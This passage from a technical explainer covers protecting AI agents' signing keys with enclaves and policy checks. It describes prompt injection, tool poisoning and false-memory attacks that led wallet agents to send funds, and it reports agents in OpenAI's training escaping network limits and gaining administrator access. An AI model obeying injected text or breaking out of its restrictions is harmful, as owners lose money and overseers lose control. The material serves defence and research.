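Theft of a single agent's key is harder to rule out. The hypervisor keeps other software out of the enclave's memory, but it can't stop someone from attaching a device to the memory bus. AWS relies on building security and memory encryption against such attacks. AWS's *Confidential computing* describes the encryption as an additional defence against physical attacks on the memory interface, and AWS says it is always on for servers with Graviton2, AMD Milan, Intel Ice Lake and later processors.

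AWS's post doesn't specify whether identical data produces identical ciphertext, but it names Total Memory Encryption as the processor feature used on Intel servers. That feature is based on the same deterministic method that TEE.fail exploited, so an interposer in such a server might reveal something about an enclave's signing key. This is an inference from the design, and no published experiment confirms it.

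The attacker would also need to get into a data centre, find the server that holds the enclave, and install the interposer unnoticed. TEE.fail also required control of the operating system to steer the secret data to the part of memory under observation. On Nitro, the hypervisor decides where an enclave's data goes, and someone who controlled the hypervisor could read the key directly. The restrictions on AWS staff described earlier limit what they can do through software, so the owner depends on locks, cameras and other staff to stop an employee from tampering with the hardware.

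For most owners, leaks to the parent instance are a more practical concern. AWS says an enclave shares no memory or processor cores with its parent, which should prevent attacks that require the two to share a core. The statement doesn't cover other parts that cores on one processor commonly share, such as the largest cache and the connection to memory.

The parent can also time the signer, because every request and signature passes through the socket. If the signing time depends on k, these timings could be enough for the lattice method, even without access to the hardware. The signer should use a well-tested constant-time library. Trail of Bits warns that if the parent forwards traffic from the internet, attacks on the enclave's cryptography can come from there too.

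Outsiders have done little testing of Nitro's defenses against side channels and physical attacks. Trail of Bits concentrated on attacks from the parent instance, and NCC Group's review left out physical security. Wilson's list of claims for AWS's proofs doesn't mention side channels or the memory bus. He says Nitro's security chip protects against physical attacks but doesn't describe any test.

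So far nobody seems to have published a successful extraction of a key from a Nitro Enclave, and it is tempting to read this as a good sign. But researchers can buy an Intel or AMD server and take it apart, whereas AWS keeps the machines that run Nitro Enclaves in its own data centres. Suppose someone considers it a 50% chance that an interposer could extract a key from a Nitro server, and thinks there is only a 5% chance that outsiders would have discovered and published this by now. The absence of a published attack should then lower the estimate to

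(0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5) ≈ 0.49,

or 49%. For a server that anyone can buy, the chance of discovery might be 80%, and the same silence would lower the estimate to 17%. These figures are invented, but they show how little can be learned from a lack of attacks on hardware that nobody can get at.

The difficulty of getting physical access to AWS's servers also protects the agent's key, since access is no easier for an attacker than for a researcher. AWS could provide better evidence by giving an independent laboratory one of its servers and an interposer, and letting it publish the results.

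## What happens when the agent is deceived into requesting a signature?

An attacker who can get an agent to read his text doesn't need to compromise the signing key, the host, the build or the hardware. Suppose the $40 invoice contains a false notice that the supplier has changed its payment address, and the agent acts on it. The enclave's measurements match the key policy, the agent's credential is genuine, and nobody has altered or replayed the request, so the enclave signs a transfer to the attacker.

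### A valid request for a harmful signature

The signer in this example is a confused deputy, a program that someone tricks into using its legitimate authority for their own purpose. The agent is one too, because it has the authority to request signatures. The signer could refuse only if it had other information about what the owner wanted, and a request with only an address, an amount and a credential doesn't provide any.

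Running the whole agent in the enclave doesn't solve this, because deception doesn't change the code that attestation covers. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026), a survey of confidential computing for AI agents, traces the problem to the fact that an agent's effective permissions are partly written in natural language, in its system prompt, the user's request and the conversation so far. A document can therefore redirect the agent without passing any login or access check. The survey concludes that hardware isolation and attestation can't directly establish whether the agent's actions still match what the user meant.

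### How a wrong request comes about

Attackers can reach the agent through the documents it reads, its tool descriptions, or its stored memory. The agent can also make a mistake without any attacker.

| Source of the wrong request | What the attacker needs | How long the effect can last |
|---|---|---|
| A document, email or web page | A way to get the agent to read it | Usually one task |
| A tool description | Control of a server that supplies tools to the agent | As long as the agent uses that server |
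| Stored memory | A conversation with the agent, or write access to its database | Until someone deletes the entry |
| Model error | No attacker | Can recur at any time |

Many agents find their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard in which each server supplies a text description of its tools. The model reads these descriptions to decide which tool to call, so a dishonest server operator can hide instructions in them, an attack called tool poisoning. The document the agent is about to sign may be harmless and show no trace of the attack. Approving a server once isn't enough to prevent such attacks. Sambrook and Sovio cite MCPoison, a flaw in the code editor Cursor that let an attacker change an MCP configuration after the user had approved it, because Cursor continued to trust the configuration by name.

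Model error produces requests that look just as valid. An agent might read $40.00 as $4,000, or pay the same invoice twice. *AgentKernel* (2026), a design for an operating system for agents, classes a poor decision that complies with policy as a reliability issue, not a security violation. The distinction helps assign blame, but the owner loses the same amount either way, and a rule that blocks a $4,000 payment works regardless of why the agent requested it.

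### False memories in a wallet agent

*Real AI Agents with Fake Memories* (Patlan, Sheng and colleagues, 2025), a Princeton-led study, describes attacks on agents built with ElizaOS, an open-source framework for agents that trade cryptocurrency and post on social media. ElizaOS keeps private keys away from the language model. The model decides when to call a wallet plugin, and only the plugin uses the key. The researchers got the agent to send them money without ever obtaining a key.

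The researchers began with an ordinary prompt injection. In a reply on X, they asked the agent for 0.001 ETH, and the agent sent it, first on the Sepolia test network and then with real money on Ethereum. They could stop this attack by marking text from outside as data and telling the model not to follow instructions in it.

The same defence failed against false memories. ElizaOS stores its conversations from every platform in one database and gives the model past entries as context. An attacker who could only chat with the agent on Discord got it to store an invented record of earlier exchanges. When a different user later asked the agent on X to make a transfer, it retrieved the record and sent the money to the attacker. The user's request contained no suspicious instructions, so checking it would not have caught the attack. In a separate test with write access to an agent's database, the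 researchers redirected a transfer on a Cosmos blockchain test network in the same way.

No prompt-based defence on X stopped a malicious request if the owner had recently made a real transfer through another channel. Patlan and colleagues explain that the model's history contained a similar transaction, so the model treated the new one as normal behaviour.

To measure how often such attacks work, they built CrAIBench, a benchmark with more than 150 blockchain tasks and 500 attacks, and tested four models from 2024 and early 2025. Stronger models resisted ordinary prompt injection better, and it almost never succeeded against Claude 3.7 Sonnet. False memories still succeeded in 55.1% of cases against the most advanced model. The benchmark placed these memories directly in the model's context, so this figure applies only after an attacker has stored one. Newer models may also do better.

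Training worked better than warnings in the prompt. The researchers fine-tuned a smaller model, Qwen-2.5-14B, on examples that included false memories. In 121 attacks on simple tasks, the attacks' success rate fell from 85.1% to 1.7%, and the model also completed more legitimate tasks while under attack. The researchers don't report testing the model against attackers who adapted to this training.

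An enclave could protect an agent's memory against someone who tampers with the database by encrypting and authenticating each entry. But the agent itself stored the false record from Discord, so the enclave would have authenticated it like any other entry.

### Two incidents at Bankr

Bankr, which runs the trading bot in the Grok transfer described earlier, had two security incidents in May 2026, and only the one on 4 May was clearly a case of deception. According to CryptoSlate, Bankr automatically creates a wallet for every X account that interacts with the bot, and whoever controls the account controls the wallet. Grok's public reply came from Grok's own account, so a check of the sender's identity would have succeeded. CryptoSlate also found that a membership token in the wallet had expanded what the wallet could transfer.

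A rule against transfers triggered by Grok's replies might have prevented the loss. Zealynx reports in a blog post that an earlier version of the bot had this rule, and Bankr's founder reportedly confirmed that it was removed before launch.

On 19 May, Bankr announced that an attacker had accessed 14 wallets. It halted transactions and promised to reimburse all losses. Yu Xian, founder of the security firm SlowMist, attributed the incident to deception that exploited the trust between Grok and Bankr's bot. But his post, reproduced in The Merkle's *Bankr Exploit Exposes AI Trading Risks As Platform Confirms Wallet Breach* (2026), cites the bot's own reply as the source, and a chatbot's account of why its operator lost money is weak evidence. The article also describes instructions in Morse code, which appear to come from the 4 May incident.

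Other evidence suggests key theft but doesn't settle the question. Bitcoinist's *Crypto AI Platform Bankr Locks Down System* (2026) reports that one victim, the entrepreneur Austen Allred, found no sign that anyone else had logged in to his Bankr account. However, an attacker who deceived the bot wouldn't have needed to log in. Bankr told victims to abandon their wallets, create new ones with new recovery phrases on a clean device, and check for malware. This advice makes sense after a key leak, but a cautious company might give it before it knew the cause.

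The size of the loss is also uncertain. The Merkle puts it at $170,000 or more, while Yu identified three addresses linked to the attacker that together held $440,000. Without a technical explanation from Bankr, the cause of the 19 May incident remains unknown, so it isn't clear whether better key storage would have prevented it.

### Committing to a document in advance

Sambrook and Sovio built and tested a system that checks an agent's requests before they reach a signing key. Their agent signs files, emails and Git commits with a key in a hardware keystore. Each request passes through five layers:

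1. The operator registers the agent in advance and lists the tools it may use.
2. For each conversation, the agent gets a token that contains the user's original request, which the agent can't change. In the tests, a token was valid for five minutes and 15 signatures.
3. Fixed rules check the token, the tool and, if the operator has committed to a particular document, the document's hash.
4. A second language model, the judge, compares the signing request with the user's original request. A human must then approve it if the judge is unsure, if the agent has fetched web pages, or if nobody has committed to a document.
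5. The keystore signs and returns only the signature.

The commitment is the most important of these checks. Before the agent reads anything from outside, the operator computes the hash h = SHA-256(m) of the intended document m and stores it where the agent can't change it. When the agent later requests a signature on a document m′, the software refuses unless SHA-256(m′) equals h. The check takes less than a millisecond and works against any deception that leads to a different document, because the comparison doesn't depend on the model. Each new commitment replaces the previous one, so an attacker can't get the agent to sign an earlier approved document instead of the current one.

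However, the operator has to know the exact document beforehand. A developer who has already approved a patch and wants the agent to commit it unchanged can supply its hash. If the developer asks the agent to find and fix a bug, there is nothing to hash until the agent has read the code and written the fix.

Sambrook and Sovio suggest extending the idea to payments by committing to the recipient and amount before the agent reads the invoice. This would protect the $40 payment if the owner already had the supplier's address. If the address first appears in the invoice, the owner can't commit to it until someone has read the invoice and checked it.

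### What the tests found

To test attacks through documents, Sambrook and Sovio used a template from AgentDojo, a public benchmark for prompt injection. They combined three tasks with four attacker goals and ran each combination four times on each of three models, for a total of 144 trials with the checks and 144 without. They told the models to follow all instructions without refusing, so that the models' own caution would not hide the effect of the checks.

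| Attacker's goal | Trials per condition | Success without the checks | Success with all checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Have the agent sign a different document | 72 | 22.2% | 0% |
| Have it sign an extra document before the main task | 36 | 5.6% | 0% |
| Have it reveal the private key | 36 | 22.2% | 0% |
| All goals | 144 | 18.1% | 0% |

The condition without checks differed by goal. For the attacks on signing, the agent used the keystore, but the researchers switched off the other layers. These attacks succeeded in 18 of 108 trials (16.7%), which shows that keeping a key in a keystore doesn't prevent its misuse. For key theft, the researchers removed the keystore and put the key in an ordinary file that the agent could read. The overall success rate of 18.1% combines the two setups.

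The zeros in the last column follow largely from the design, since there is no key file for the agent to reveal and a substituted document has a different hash. The trials confirm that the software applies its rules correctly, but they can't show how it would handle attacks those rules don't cover. For example, if an attacker altered the document before the operator computed the hash, the operator would commit to the altered version and the agent could sign it.

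The models failed in different ways. Without the checks, Qwen2.5-72B signed the wrong document in 11 of 24 trials but did not reveal the key in any of 12. DeepSeek-V4-Flash signed the wrong document in only 1 of 24 but revealed the key in 6 of 12. Only 1 of 48 attacks succeeded against a fourth model, Minimax-M27. The researchers left it out of the totals because the checks had almost nothing to prevent.

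Sambrook and Sovio also tested tool poisoning. Attacks from MCPTox, a public collection of poisoned tool descriptions, succeeded in 37% to 48% of trials, depending on the model. When the researchers adapted them to signing tools, the rate fell to between 3% and 9%. Three attacks they then wrote specifically for signing succeeded in all nine trials against gpt-oss-120b, eight of nine against DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and none against Qwen2.5-72B. With a committed hash, none of these three attacks worked against any model.

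The checks didn't stop the agents from completing legitimate work. The agents completed all 20 harmless tasks they attempted, a total that includes tasks run with and without the checks.

### When nobody can commit in advance

Without a committed hash, the judge is the only automatic check on whether the agent is signing the document the user meant. It receives the user's request and basic facts about the signing call, such as the tool and the file's name and size, but not the document itself, so instructions in the document can't reach it directly.

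Sambrook and Sovio tested the judge with the other protections against substitution switched off. When the user had named a document and the attacker's substitute had an unrelated name, the judge stopped every attack. When the substitute looked plausible, the judge blocked none in 60 trials, and the attacks succeeded about as often as they did without a judge. It also didn't help when the user hadn't named a document, because it had nothing to compare the request with.

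The system therefore relies on human approval whenever nobody has committed to a document. In one test, the user asked the agent to process an inbox and sign whatever needed signing, and an attacker used a poisoned tool description to try to add another document. Without the checks, the attack succeeded in 87% of trials against one model and 100% against another. With human approval required, it never succeeded, even though the judge approved all 264 signing calls.

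No human took part in these attack trials. The software held each request until the time limit expired and then rejected it. In the corresponding harmless task, the software approved the request automatically. The tests show that the agent can't get a signature while it waits for an answer, but not whether a person would notice that the document was wrong.

A human approver who sees only a plausible file name could make the same mistake as the judge. The approver needs to see what the key will sign. For a payment, that means at least the recipient and amount, taken from the transaction itself because the agent's summary could repeat the attacker's false claims.

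Frequent requests also cause approval fatigue, in which people start approving requests without checking them. The prototype doesn't limit how many requests it sends to the operator. The judge can reduce that number by blocking obvious attacks first, though it adds about a second to each signature. With 20 agents sharing one judge, the average wait was almost 24 seconds.

### What carries over to an enclave

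Sambrook and Sovio ran the attack trials on SoftHSM, a program that imitates a hardware keystore. They used a real TPM only to check compatibility and measure speed, and they didn't test an enclave. They also used a fixed set of attacks and assumed that nobody had compromised the operating system. Any conclusions about enclaves therefore rest on argument:

- **Misuse despite secure storage.** This should also apply to an enclave that signs every authenticated request.
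- **The hash comparison.** An enclave could perform the same comparison and protect it better. In the study, the comparison runs in ordinary software, which an intruder with control of the host could switch off. In an enclave, it would be part of the measured program. The host would still deliver the committed hash, so the operator should sign it, and the enclave needs a way to recognise an old commitment.
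- **Human approval.** The approver's answer also passes through the host, so the enclave must verify that it came from the approver and applies to this particular transaction.
- **The success rates.** These depend on the models, prompts and attacks, so an owner shouldn't expect 18.1%, or any other particular figure, from a different agent.

The checks also cover only requests that pass through them. Sambrook and Sovio warn against letting ordinary Git or SSH programs use the agent's key, because those programs contact the keystore directly and skip the checks. An enclave's owner could make the same mistake by leaving open a maintenance interface that signs without checking.

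### Treating the model as untrusted

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), by researchers at Google, Nvidia, several universities and security companies, argues that developers should treat the model the way an operating system treats an unknown program. They should assume nothing about its behaviour and check each of its actions with a reference monitor, a component that permits or rejects actions under fixed rules and that the model can't alter or bypass. The rules should hold whether a harmful request comes from an attacker, a model error or a model pursuing the wrong goal. An enclave that applies a signing policy can be the reference monitor for signatures.

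*Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) notes that security engineers try to keep the trusted computing base small and predictable, but that in many AI systems a central part of it is the model, whose behaviour is probabilistic. If an enclave signs whatever the agent requests, the owner has to trust the model, even if the enclave's own program is short. If the enclave enforces a policy, the owner no longer has to trust the model to avoid payments the policy forbids.

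*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* also explains why a second language model makes a weak reference monitor. Engineers can specify which actions an ordinary program must refuse and, at least in principle, prove that it refuses them. No such specification exists for a language model, and attackers can write inputs that deceive the judge as well as the agent. In Sambrook and Sovio's tests, for example, 60 plausible substitutes passed the judge.

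Outside checks may still be needed even as models get better at resisting attacks. Minimax-M27 resisted almost every attack, and OpenClaw withstood the public challenge described earlier. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* accepts that robust models reduce successful attacks, but argues that attackers who adapt to a defence have repeatedly got past it. Even a low success rate may be too high for a wallet. If each attempt had an independent 0.1% chance of success, an attacker who made 1,000 attempts would have about a 63% chance (1 − 0.999^1000) of obtaining at least one harmful signature.

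Capable agents may also break out of whatever confines them. In 2026, agents in OpenAI's internal training and evaluations bypassed their network restrictions through a shared service for software packages. They compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster. No outside attacker directed them. The paper argues in response that the restrictions were incomplete, because the package service could make internet requests on the agents' behalf and let separate runs communicate.

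This reply is only partly reassuring, since one can describe almost any breakout afterwards as a gap in the restrictions. But a signer is much simpler than a package service. It accepts a few kinds of request and returns a signature or a refusal, so its developers have far fewer routes to check. They should still expect the agent to look for bugs and send malformed requests.

Human mistakes can undermine the rules too. The paper analyses eleven attacks, including one on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Claude Code required human approval for many commands that could send data to unknown servers, but exempted a common network-testing command. A prompt injection could use that command to leak secrets from a .env file.

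Correct enforcement also can't make up for a rule that doesn't express what the owner meant. A signing policy that allows payments of up to $100 to any address allows the $40 transfer to the attacker. An instruction such as "pay my suppliers" doesn't specify who counts as a supplier or how to confirm a change of address. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* treats translating such instructions into precise, verifiable rules as an open research problem.

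## Which limits still hold when the agent has been deceived?

A rule protects the owner's money only if the agent can't waive it. Turnkey's *Agentic security* describes Freysa, an AI agent that in November 2024 controlled about $47,000 in cryptocurrency and was told never to transfer it. Anyone could message it, and whoever got it to pay out would win the money. After 481 failed attempts, one message got it to redefine its own transfer function, and it paid out everything. Turnkey sells wallets with a policy engine, so it has a commercial interest in the story, but the rule existed only in the agent's instructions, and a signer that refused all transfers would have kept the money in the wallet even after the agent was deceived.

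### Rules a signer can check

The agent that pays the $40 invoice could work under rules like these:

| Rule | Example | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted recipients | Only suppliers the owner has approved | Paying an approved supplier too much |
| Permitted contracts and functions | Only transfers of the stablecoin USDC | Harmful values in a permitted function |
| Amount cap | At most $100 per payment | Many small payments |
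| Rate limit | At most $500 per day | A slow drain |
| Expiry | No signatures after Friday | Signatures that stay usable after Friday |
| Simulation | Refuse if a trial run shows an unexpected loss | Changes between the trial run and the real transaction |

An amount cap also protects against the agent's own mistakes. According to Turnkey, the agent Lobstar Wilde misread a response from another program and sent a stranger 52,439,000 tokens instead of the intended 52,439. Turnkey values the tokens sent at roughly $250,000, while the title of pashpashpash's post puts the loss at $450,000. A $100 cap would have blocked the transfer at either value.

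*AESP* (Wang, 2026), a proposed protocol for agents' payments, combines eight such checks, including a review of the agent's first payment and a minimum balance. If a request fails a check, the owner has to approve it. The signer checks the budget and reserves the amount in one step, so simultaneous requests can't exceed the budget.

An owner can give an agent several policies, and a payment has to satisfy only one of them. A loose policy, such as one allowing $100 to anyone, therefore permits payments that a stricter policy naming the suppliers would block. The agent can request a policy change, but the signer accepts it only with the owner's signature, and raising a limit also requires a fingerprint or face scan. Wang hypothesises that the checks block at least 90% of unauthorised transactions while stopping or delaying at most 5% of legitimate ones.

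### Why the signer has to decode the transaction

An ECDSA signature covers a hash of the transaction, and nobody can work out the recipient or the amount from the hash. Suppose the agent sends the enclave only the hash, with a note describing it as a $40 payment to the supplier. The enclave can check the note against the rules, but its signature will authorise whatever transaction produced the hash. Signing without being able to read the contents is called blind signing.

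To avoid it, the enclave needs the whole transaction:

1. It decodes the transaction into its fields, which include the blockchain, the transaction number, the recipient, the amount of ETH, the fee and a data field.
2. It decodes the data field. In a USDC payment, the recipient field contains the address of the USDC contract, and the amount of ETH is zero. The supplier's address and the real amount are in the data, after a four-byte code for the function `transfer`. USDC has six decimal places, so $40 appears as 40,000,000.
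3. It applies the rules to these values.
4. It computes z from the same transaction and signs it.

A signer that skipped the second step would count every USDC payment as $0. An enclave that can't decode a request should refuse it or, as in Wang's design, pass it to the owner. The Ethereum Foundation advises against any interface that signs arbitrary bytes. It also recommends strictly separating message types so that an attacker can't pass off a transaction as, for example, a login request.

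Agents that sign code have the same problem. A Git commit contains the author, a message and a hash of the project's files, but not the files. To enforce a rule such as "change only the documentation", the enclave has to receive the files and recompute the hash.

### The Bybit theft

On 21 February 2025, thieves took about $1.5 billion from Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange, without stealing a signing key. Bybit kept the money in a smart contract from the wallet maker Safe, and the contract required signatures from at least three authorised people to release funds. The thieves had compromised a Safe developer's computer and changed the web page where Bybit's signers approved transactions.

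Rivas, Santos and Sanz (2025), in *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack*, reconstruct the theft from the altered page and the blockchain records:

1. Bybit's staff prepared what looked like a routine transfer between the company's own wallets.
2. When an authorised signer approved it, the altered page sent different data to the signer's wallet device. The page itself apparently still displayed the routine transfer.
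3. After each signature, the page put the original data back into the record, so that the next signer would see nothing unusual.
4. The thieves submitted the replaced transaction with the signatures, and Safe's contract accepted them as valid.
5. The transaction used `delegatecall`, an operation that runs another contract's code as if it were the wallet's own. That code overwrote the address at which the wallet looks up its program.
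6. The wallet now ran the thieves' program, which let them take everything.

The thieves had named their function `transfer` and set its amount to zero, so neither an amount cap nor a rule allowing any function called `transfer` would have stopped the transaction. Only the unknown contract, the unknown recipient and the operation type differed from a normal payment. Even the operation type, `delegatecall`, might not have alarmed a person, because Bybit had made a legitimate `delegatecall` in January.

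The signers' devices received the real data but didn't make it easy to understand. Some wallet devices display only a hash. Others support EIP-712, a standard for showing the fields of a message, but Rivas and colleagues point out that it doesn't make a nested contract call readable. They think a separate service that checked transactions against fixed policies might have prevented the theft. Trail of Bits' *How Threat Modeling Could Have Prevented the $1.5B Bybit Hack* (2025) recommends disabling `delegatecall`, restricting where money can go, delaying large movements, and comparing hashes on a separate computer. It acknowledges that its assessment of Bybit's procedures is partly guesswork from outside.

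A simulation doesn't help if it runs on the wrong data. CertiK's *Bybit Incident Technical Analysis* reports that in an earlier, similar attack on the lending company Radiant Capital, neither on-screen review of the transactions nor simulation revealed the substitution. An enclave avoids this problem if it decodes, simulates and signs the same bytes.

### A worked loss bound

Suppose an agent's wallet holds $10,000, and the signer allows $500 a day. An attacker gains control of the agent's requests, and the owner notices and stops the signer after 36 hours.

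With a rolling window, the signer adds up the payments of the previous 24 hours before it signs. The attacker can take $500 at once and another $500 after 24 hours. He would have to wait until hour 48 for a third payment, so he gets at most $1,000.

If a $500 daily limit counts by calendar day, the total resets at midnight. An attacker who starts at 6 p.m. on Monday can take $500 that evening, $500 on Tuesday and $500 just after midnight on Wednesday. He has $1,500 by the time the owner stops the signer at 6 a.m. on Wednesday, 36 hours after the attack began. With the same 36-hour delay, any attack that starts after noon spans three calendar days.

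For a daily cap C and a detection time of T hours, the most he can take is

- C × (⌊T/24⌋ + 1) with a rolling window, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down
- C × (⌈T/24⌉ + 1) with calendar days, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up

and never more than the balance.

*Release-Bound Withdrawal Authorization for Bitcoin Custody* (2026) tested both kinds of window with real software. The fixed window let through three payments of 49,000 satoshis (0.00049 bitcoin) each, while the rolling window let through two. The ratio is again three to two, but the test covered only one payment schedule.

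A third kind of limit refills continuously. *Lessons Not Learned*, a paper about thefts from services that move money between blockchains, gives its bound as

loss ≤ min{V, C₀ + r·Δ},

where V is the value at risk, C₀ the starting allowance, r the refill rate and Δ the time until someone stops the attack. With $500 at the start and $500 more every 24 hours, the bound is 500 + (500/24) × 36 = $1,250. But *Lessons Not Learned* (2026) adds that if the attacker can lift the limit, he can take all of V. The agent's credential must therefore never be enough to change the cap.

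| Limit | Most the attacker can take in 36 hours |
|---|---|
| None | $10,000 |
| $500 per calendar day | $1,500 |
| $500, refilled continuously | $1,250 |
| $500 per rolling 24 hours | $1,000 |
| $500 per rolling 24 hours, approved recipients only | $0, unless he is an approved recipient or can profit from payments to one |

These figures hold only if the attacker can't reset the counter by restarting the enclave with old data, and if one cap covers the whole wallet. Wang's design sets a separate limit for each token, so a wallet with $500 limits on both USDC and ETH could lose twice as much. The signer also has to count transaction fees toward the cap, or a deceived agent could waste the balance on them.

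An allow-list of recipients protects better than any of the caps against the false change of address in the invoice, because the attacker's address isn't on the list. The agent might still pay approved suppliers up to $1,000 too much, but the owner knows who they are and can ask for the money back. However, each new supplier has to wait for the owner's approval, and a fraudster may try to deceive the owner instead.

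### Bad trades

A daily cap doesn't suit an agent that trades. If the signer counts every purchase as spending, the agent soon reaches the limit. If the signer exempts purchases because the wallet gets tokens in return, an attacker can trick the agent into buying on terms that lose money. Restricting the agent to an approved exchange doesn't prevent this, because an attacker can still trade ahead of the agent's order and drive up the price.

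A simulation before signing can detect a bad price, but the price may change before the transaction runs. Ghosh (2026), in *Proof-Gated Signing*, calls this state drift and proposes that the signer add conditions to the transaction after the simulation, such as requiring the wallet to receive at least 99% of the expected tokens. A smart contract that holds the money checks these conditions as the transaction runs and cancels it if any fails.

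Ghosh compared this with simpler defences on a test blockchain, in 140 harmful and 120 harmless scenarios:

| Defence | Harmful scenarios prevented | Harmless scenarios allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Allow-list | 71.4% | 83.3% |
| Simulation and policy check before signing | 57.9% | 97.5% |
| The same, plus conditions in the transaction | 93.6% | 97.5% |

In 50 of the harmful scenarios, the attacker changed something after the check. Simulation alone prevented none of these attacks, but with the added conditions the attacker gained nothing in any of them. Simulation can also make a reviewer more likely to approve an attack. A language model reviewing transactions approved an attack through an upgradeable exchange in two of five cases before it saw the clean simulation results, and in all five afterward.

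The nine attacks that got past all the checks drained funds slowly. Each trade lost about 1.8%, less than the 3% the policy allowed, and only a $5,000 limit on total losses per session stopped them. Ghosh designed both the defence and the attacks, and warns that the percentages don't predict how well the defence would work elsewhere.

### Signatures that grant standing permission

Some signatures move no money immediately but let someone else move it later. The owner of a token can approve a spender, who may then transfer up to a set amount to any address. A permit does the same with a signed message that the spender submits.

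*Signed, Valid, and Unauthorized* (You, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) explains that a permit's deadline misleads people because it limits when the spender can submit the permit, but not when he can use the permission. In one test, a permit named the right shop, the right token and the exact approved amount, 285.09 USDC, and its deadline fell within the period the buyer had set. A simulated attacker submitted it at once and moved the money to his own address 30 days after that period had ended.

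In the worked example, a signer that counted only transfers would count a $10,000 permit as $0 toward the daily cap, and the attacker could then empty the wallet whenever he liked. If the permit had no upper limit, he could also take whatever the owner deposited later.

To test how well common checks detect such signatures, the researchers generated 2,130 signed objects and attacked them using the actual contract code or close substitutes. Of these objects, 1,680 allowed transfers outside the buyer's instructions. Simulating the intended payment missed half of those. Two other checks, one of the displayed fields and expiry and the other against an allow-list of addresses, accepted the same 265 harmful objects.

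One paper concludes that a signature stays within a buyer's instructions only if it fixes who can receive the money, how much they can receive in total, and when the transfer can run. The total has to include repeated payments, since permission to take $500 a day for a week allows $3,500 to be taken. A permit, which is a signed approval for another account to spend tokens, cannot meet these conditions whatever values it contains. An ERC-3009 authorisation can, and USDC supports it.

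The researchers' own checker, Closure, applied these conditions and made no mistakes on the 2,130 objects. They also wrote most of the attacks, but an independent search tool found no way to bypass Closure in a smaller sample. They didn't collect signatures from real agents, so the results don't show how often such permissions cause losses.

An enclave could refuse to sign any approvals and permits except those for a few known contracts. If the agent needs others, the enclave could refuse unlimited ones and count the full amount of the rest against the daily cap when it signs them.

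### Where to enforce the rules

*Agent-to-Agent Finance* argues that hard limits belong as close to the wallet as possible. The enclave is one such place. Its program can apply any rule it can compute, to documents and code as well as payments. The agent can act freely within those rules, but they don't bind someone who has stolen the key through a malicious build or a physical attack.

A smart-contract account still limits how much that thief can take. The contract holds the money and lets the agent's key spend up to, say, $500 a day. *SoK* (2026), a survey of payments between agents, describes accounts whose code checks the signature and the spending rules before each operation. The owner has to keep the key that can change these rules away from the agent. The agent's key also must not be able to authorize replacing the contract's code, which is what the signatures at Bybit did. The contract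 can't check whether an invoice or a Git commit is legitimate, and the checks it does make cost money. Ghosh's checks added a median of about 41,000 gas to each transaction, or roughly $1 at the prices he uses.

### Splitting the key among several holders

Schnorr signatures show how multi-party computation (MPC) works. Two machines hold shares x₁ and x₂ that add up to the signing key x:

1. Each machine picks its own random number, r₁ or r₂, and they multiply g^r₁ by g^r₂ to get R.
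2. Both compute e = H(R, m) for the message m.
3. The first computes s₁ = r₁ + e·x₁, and the second computes s₂ = r₂ + e·x₂.
4. The sum s₁ + s₂ equals (r₁ + r₂) + e·x, which is a valid signature value for the whole key.

Real protocols need further steps in case one machine cheats, and ECDSA requires more work because it divides by k. This extra work probably contributes to the delay of several seconds that led MetaMask to prefer a TEE.

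When multi-party computation (MPC) splits a key between two machines, an attacker who takes over one can't sign alone. But to stop a deceived agent, the second machine has to decode the transaction and check the rules itself. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (2026) identifies the most dangerous failure as the agent, the policy engine and the signer sharing credentials or an environment, because an attacker can then compromise all three together. MPC can also be combined with TEEs. The Ethereum Foundation advises institutions to spread valuable keys over enclaves run by independent operators, and to use a single enclave only for trials or everyday funds.

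The custody company Cobo launched an MPC wallet for agents in 2026. MPost's *Cobo Introduces AI-Focused Agentic Wallet To Enable Secure Autonomous Blockchain Transactions* says each task begins with a "Pact", a set of limits that expires when the task is done. In one mode, the user must also authorise each transaction. Another mode is for frequent, low-risk payments. The article repeats Cobo's criticism that TEEs rely heavily on software, which is partly fair for Nitro because its isolation depends on a hypervisor. It also repeats Cobo's claim that TEEs put assets at risk if someone manipulates the language model, but this applies equally to MPC if nobody checks the request. The article says the infrastructure enforces the Pact but doesn't say which machines do so, or who could change it.

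human.tech's *Would You Trust an AI Agent With Your Private Key?* (2026) promotes a wallet that splits the key between the user and an enclave. In its example, the agent may spend $2,000 through three approved contracts and needs the owner's consent for any other. The agent trades at 4 a.m. while the owner sleeps, so some software must be able to use the owner's share without him. The post doesn't explain where that share is, which makes it hard to judge how much the split protects.

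### Confirmation on a separate device

Ledger makes small devices that keep a signing key and sign only after the user presses a button. In July 2026, it launched Ledger Agent Stack, a set of tools that let an agent read balances and prepare transactions but require a person to confirm each transaction on the device. Ledger (2026) claims that a compromised agent can ask for a signature but can't make the device sign. SC Media goes further in *Ledger launches open-source toolkit for secure AI agents* (2026), writing that the design prevents anyone from moving the funds even if the agent's software is compromised.

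The person approving a transaction can be deceived as well. Bybit's signers approved the transaction that led to the theft on Ledger devices, according to BlockSec's *#2 Bybit Incident* (2026). Ledger's Clear Signing is meant to help by showing readable details on the device's own screen, where the agent can't alter them. This should work well for a simple payment. Complex contract calls are harder to display, and some fraudsters create addresses that match a real one in the first and last digits, which are often all that people compare. Ledger says the tools are in early development.

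Requiring the owner's confirmation restricts the agent's autonomy the most. An agent can notice at night that a price has fallen and prepare a trade, but the trade waits until the owner wakes up. In another post, Ledger describes a middle option in which policies determine what can happen automatically and people approve only risky or unusual actions, so the automatic payments again depend on those policies.

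The table compares the four places for each attacker introduced at the beginning. "Limits" means that the attacker can still cause losses, but only within the rules.

| Attacker controls | Rules in the enclave | Smart-contract account | Several key holders | Confirmation on a device |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The host | Limits, if he can't reset the counter | Limits | Stops him if he controls too few holders | Stops him unless the person approves |
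| The build or access policy | No protection | Limits, unless he can change the contract | Helps if the holders use separately built software | Stops him, unless he controls the device's own software |
| The physical hardware | No protection | Limits | Helps if the machines are in different places | Stops him, because the server has no key |
| The agent's inputs | Limits | Limits | Limits only if a holder checks the rules | Stops what the person recognises as wrong |
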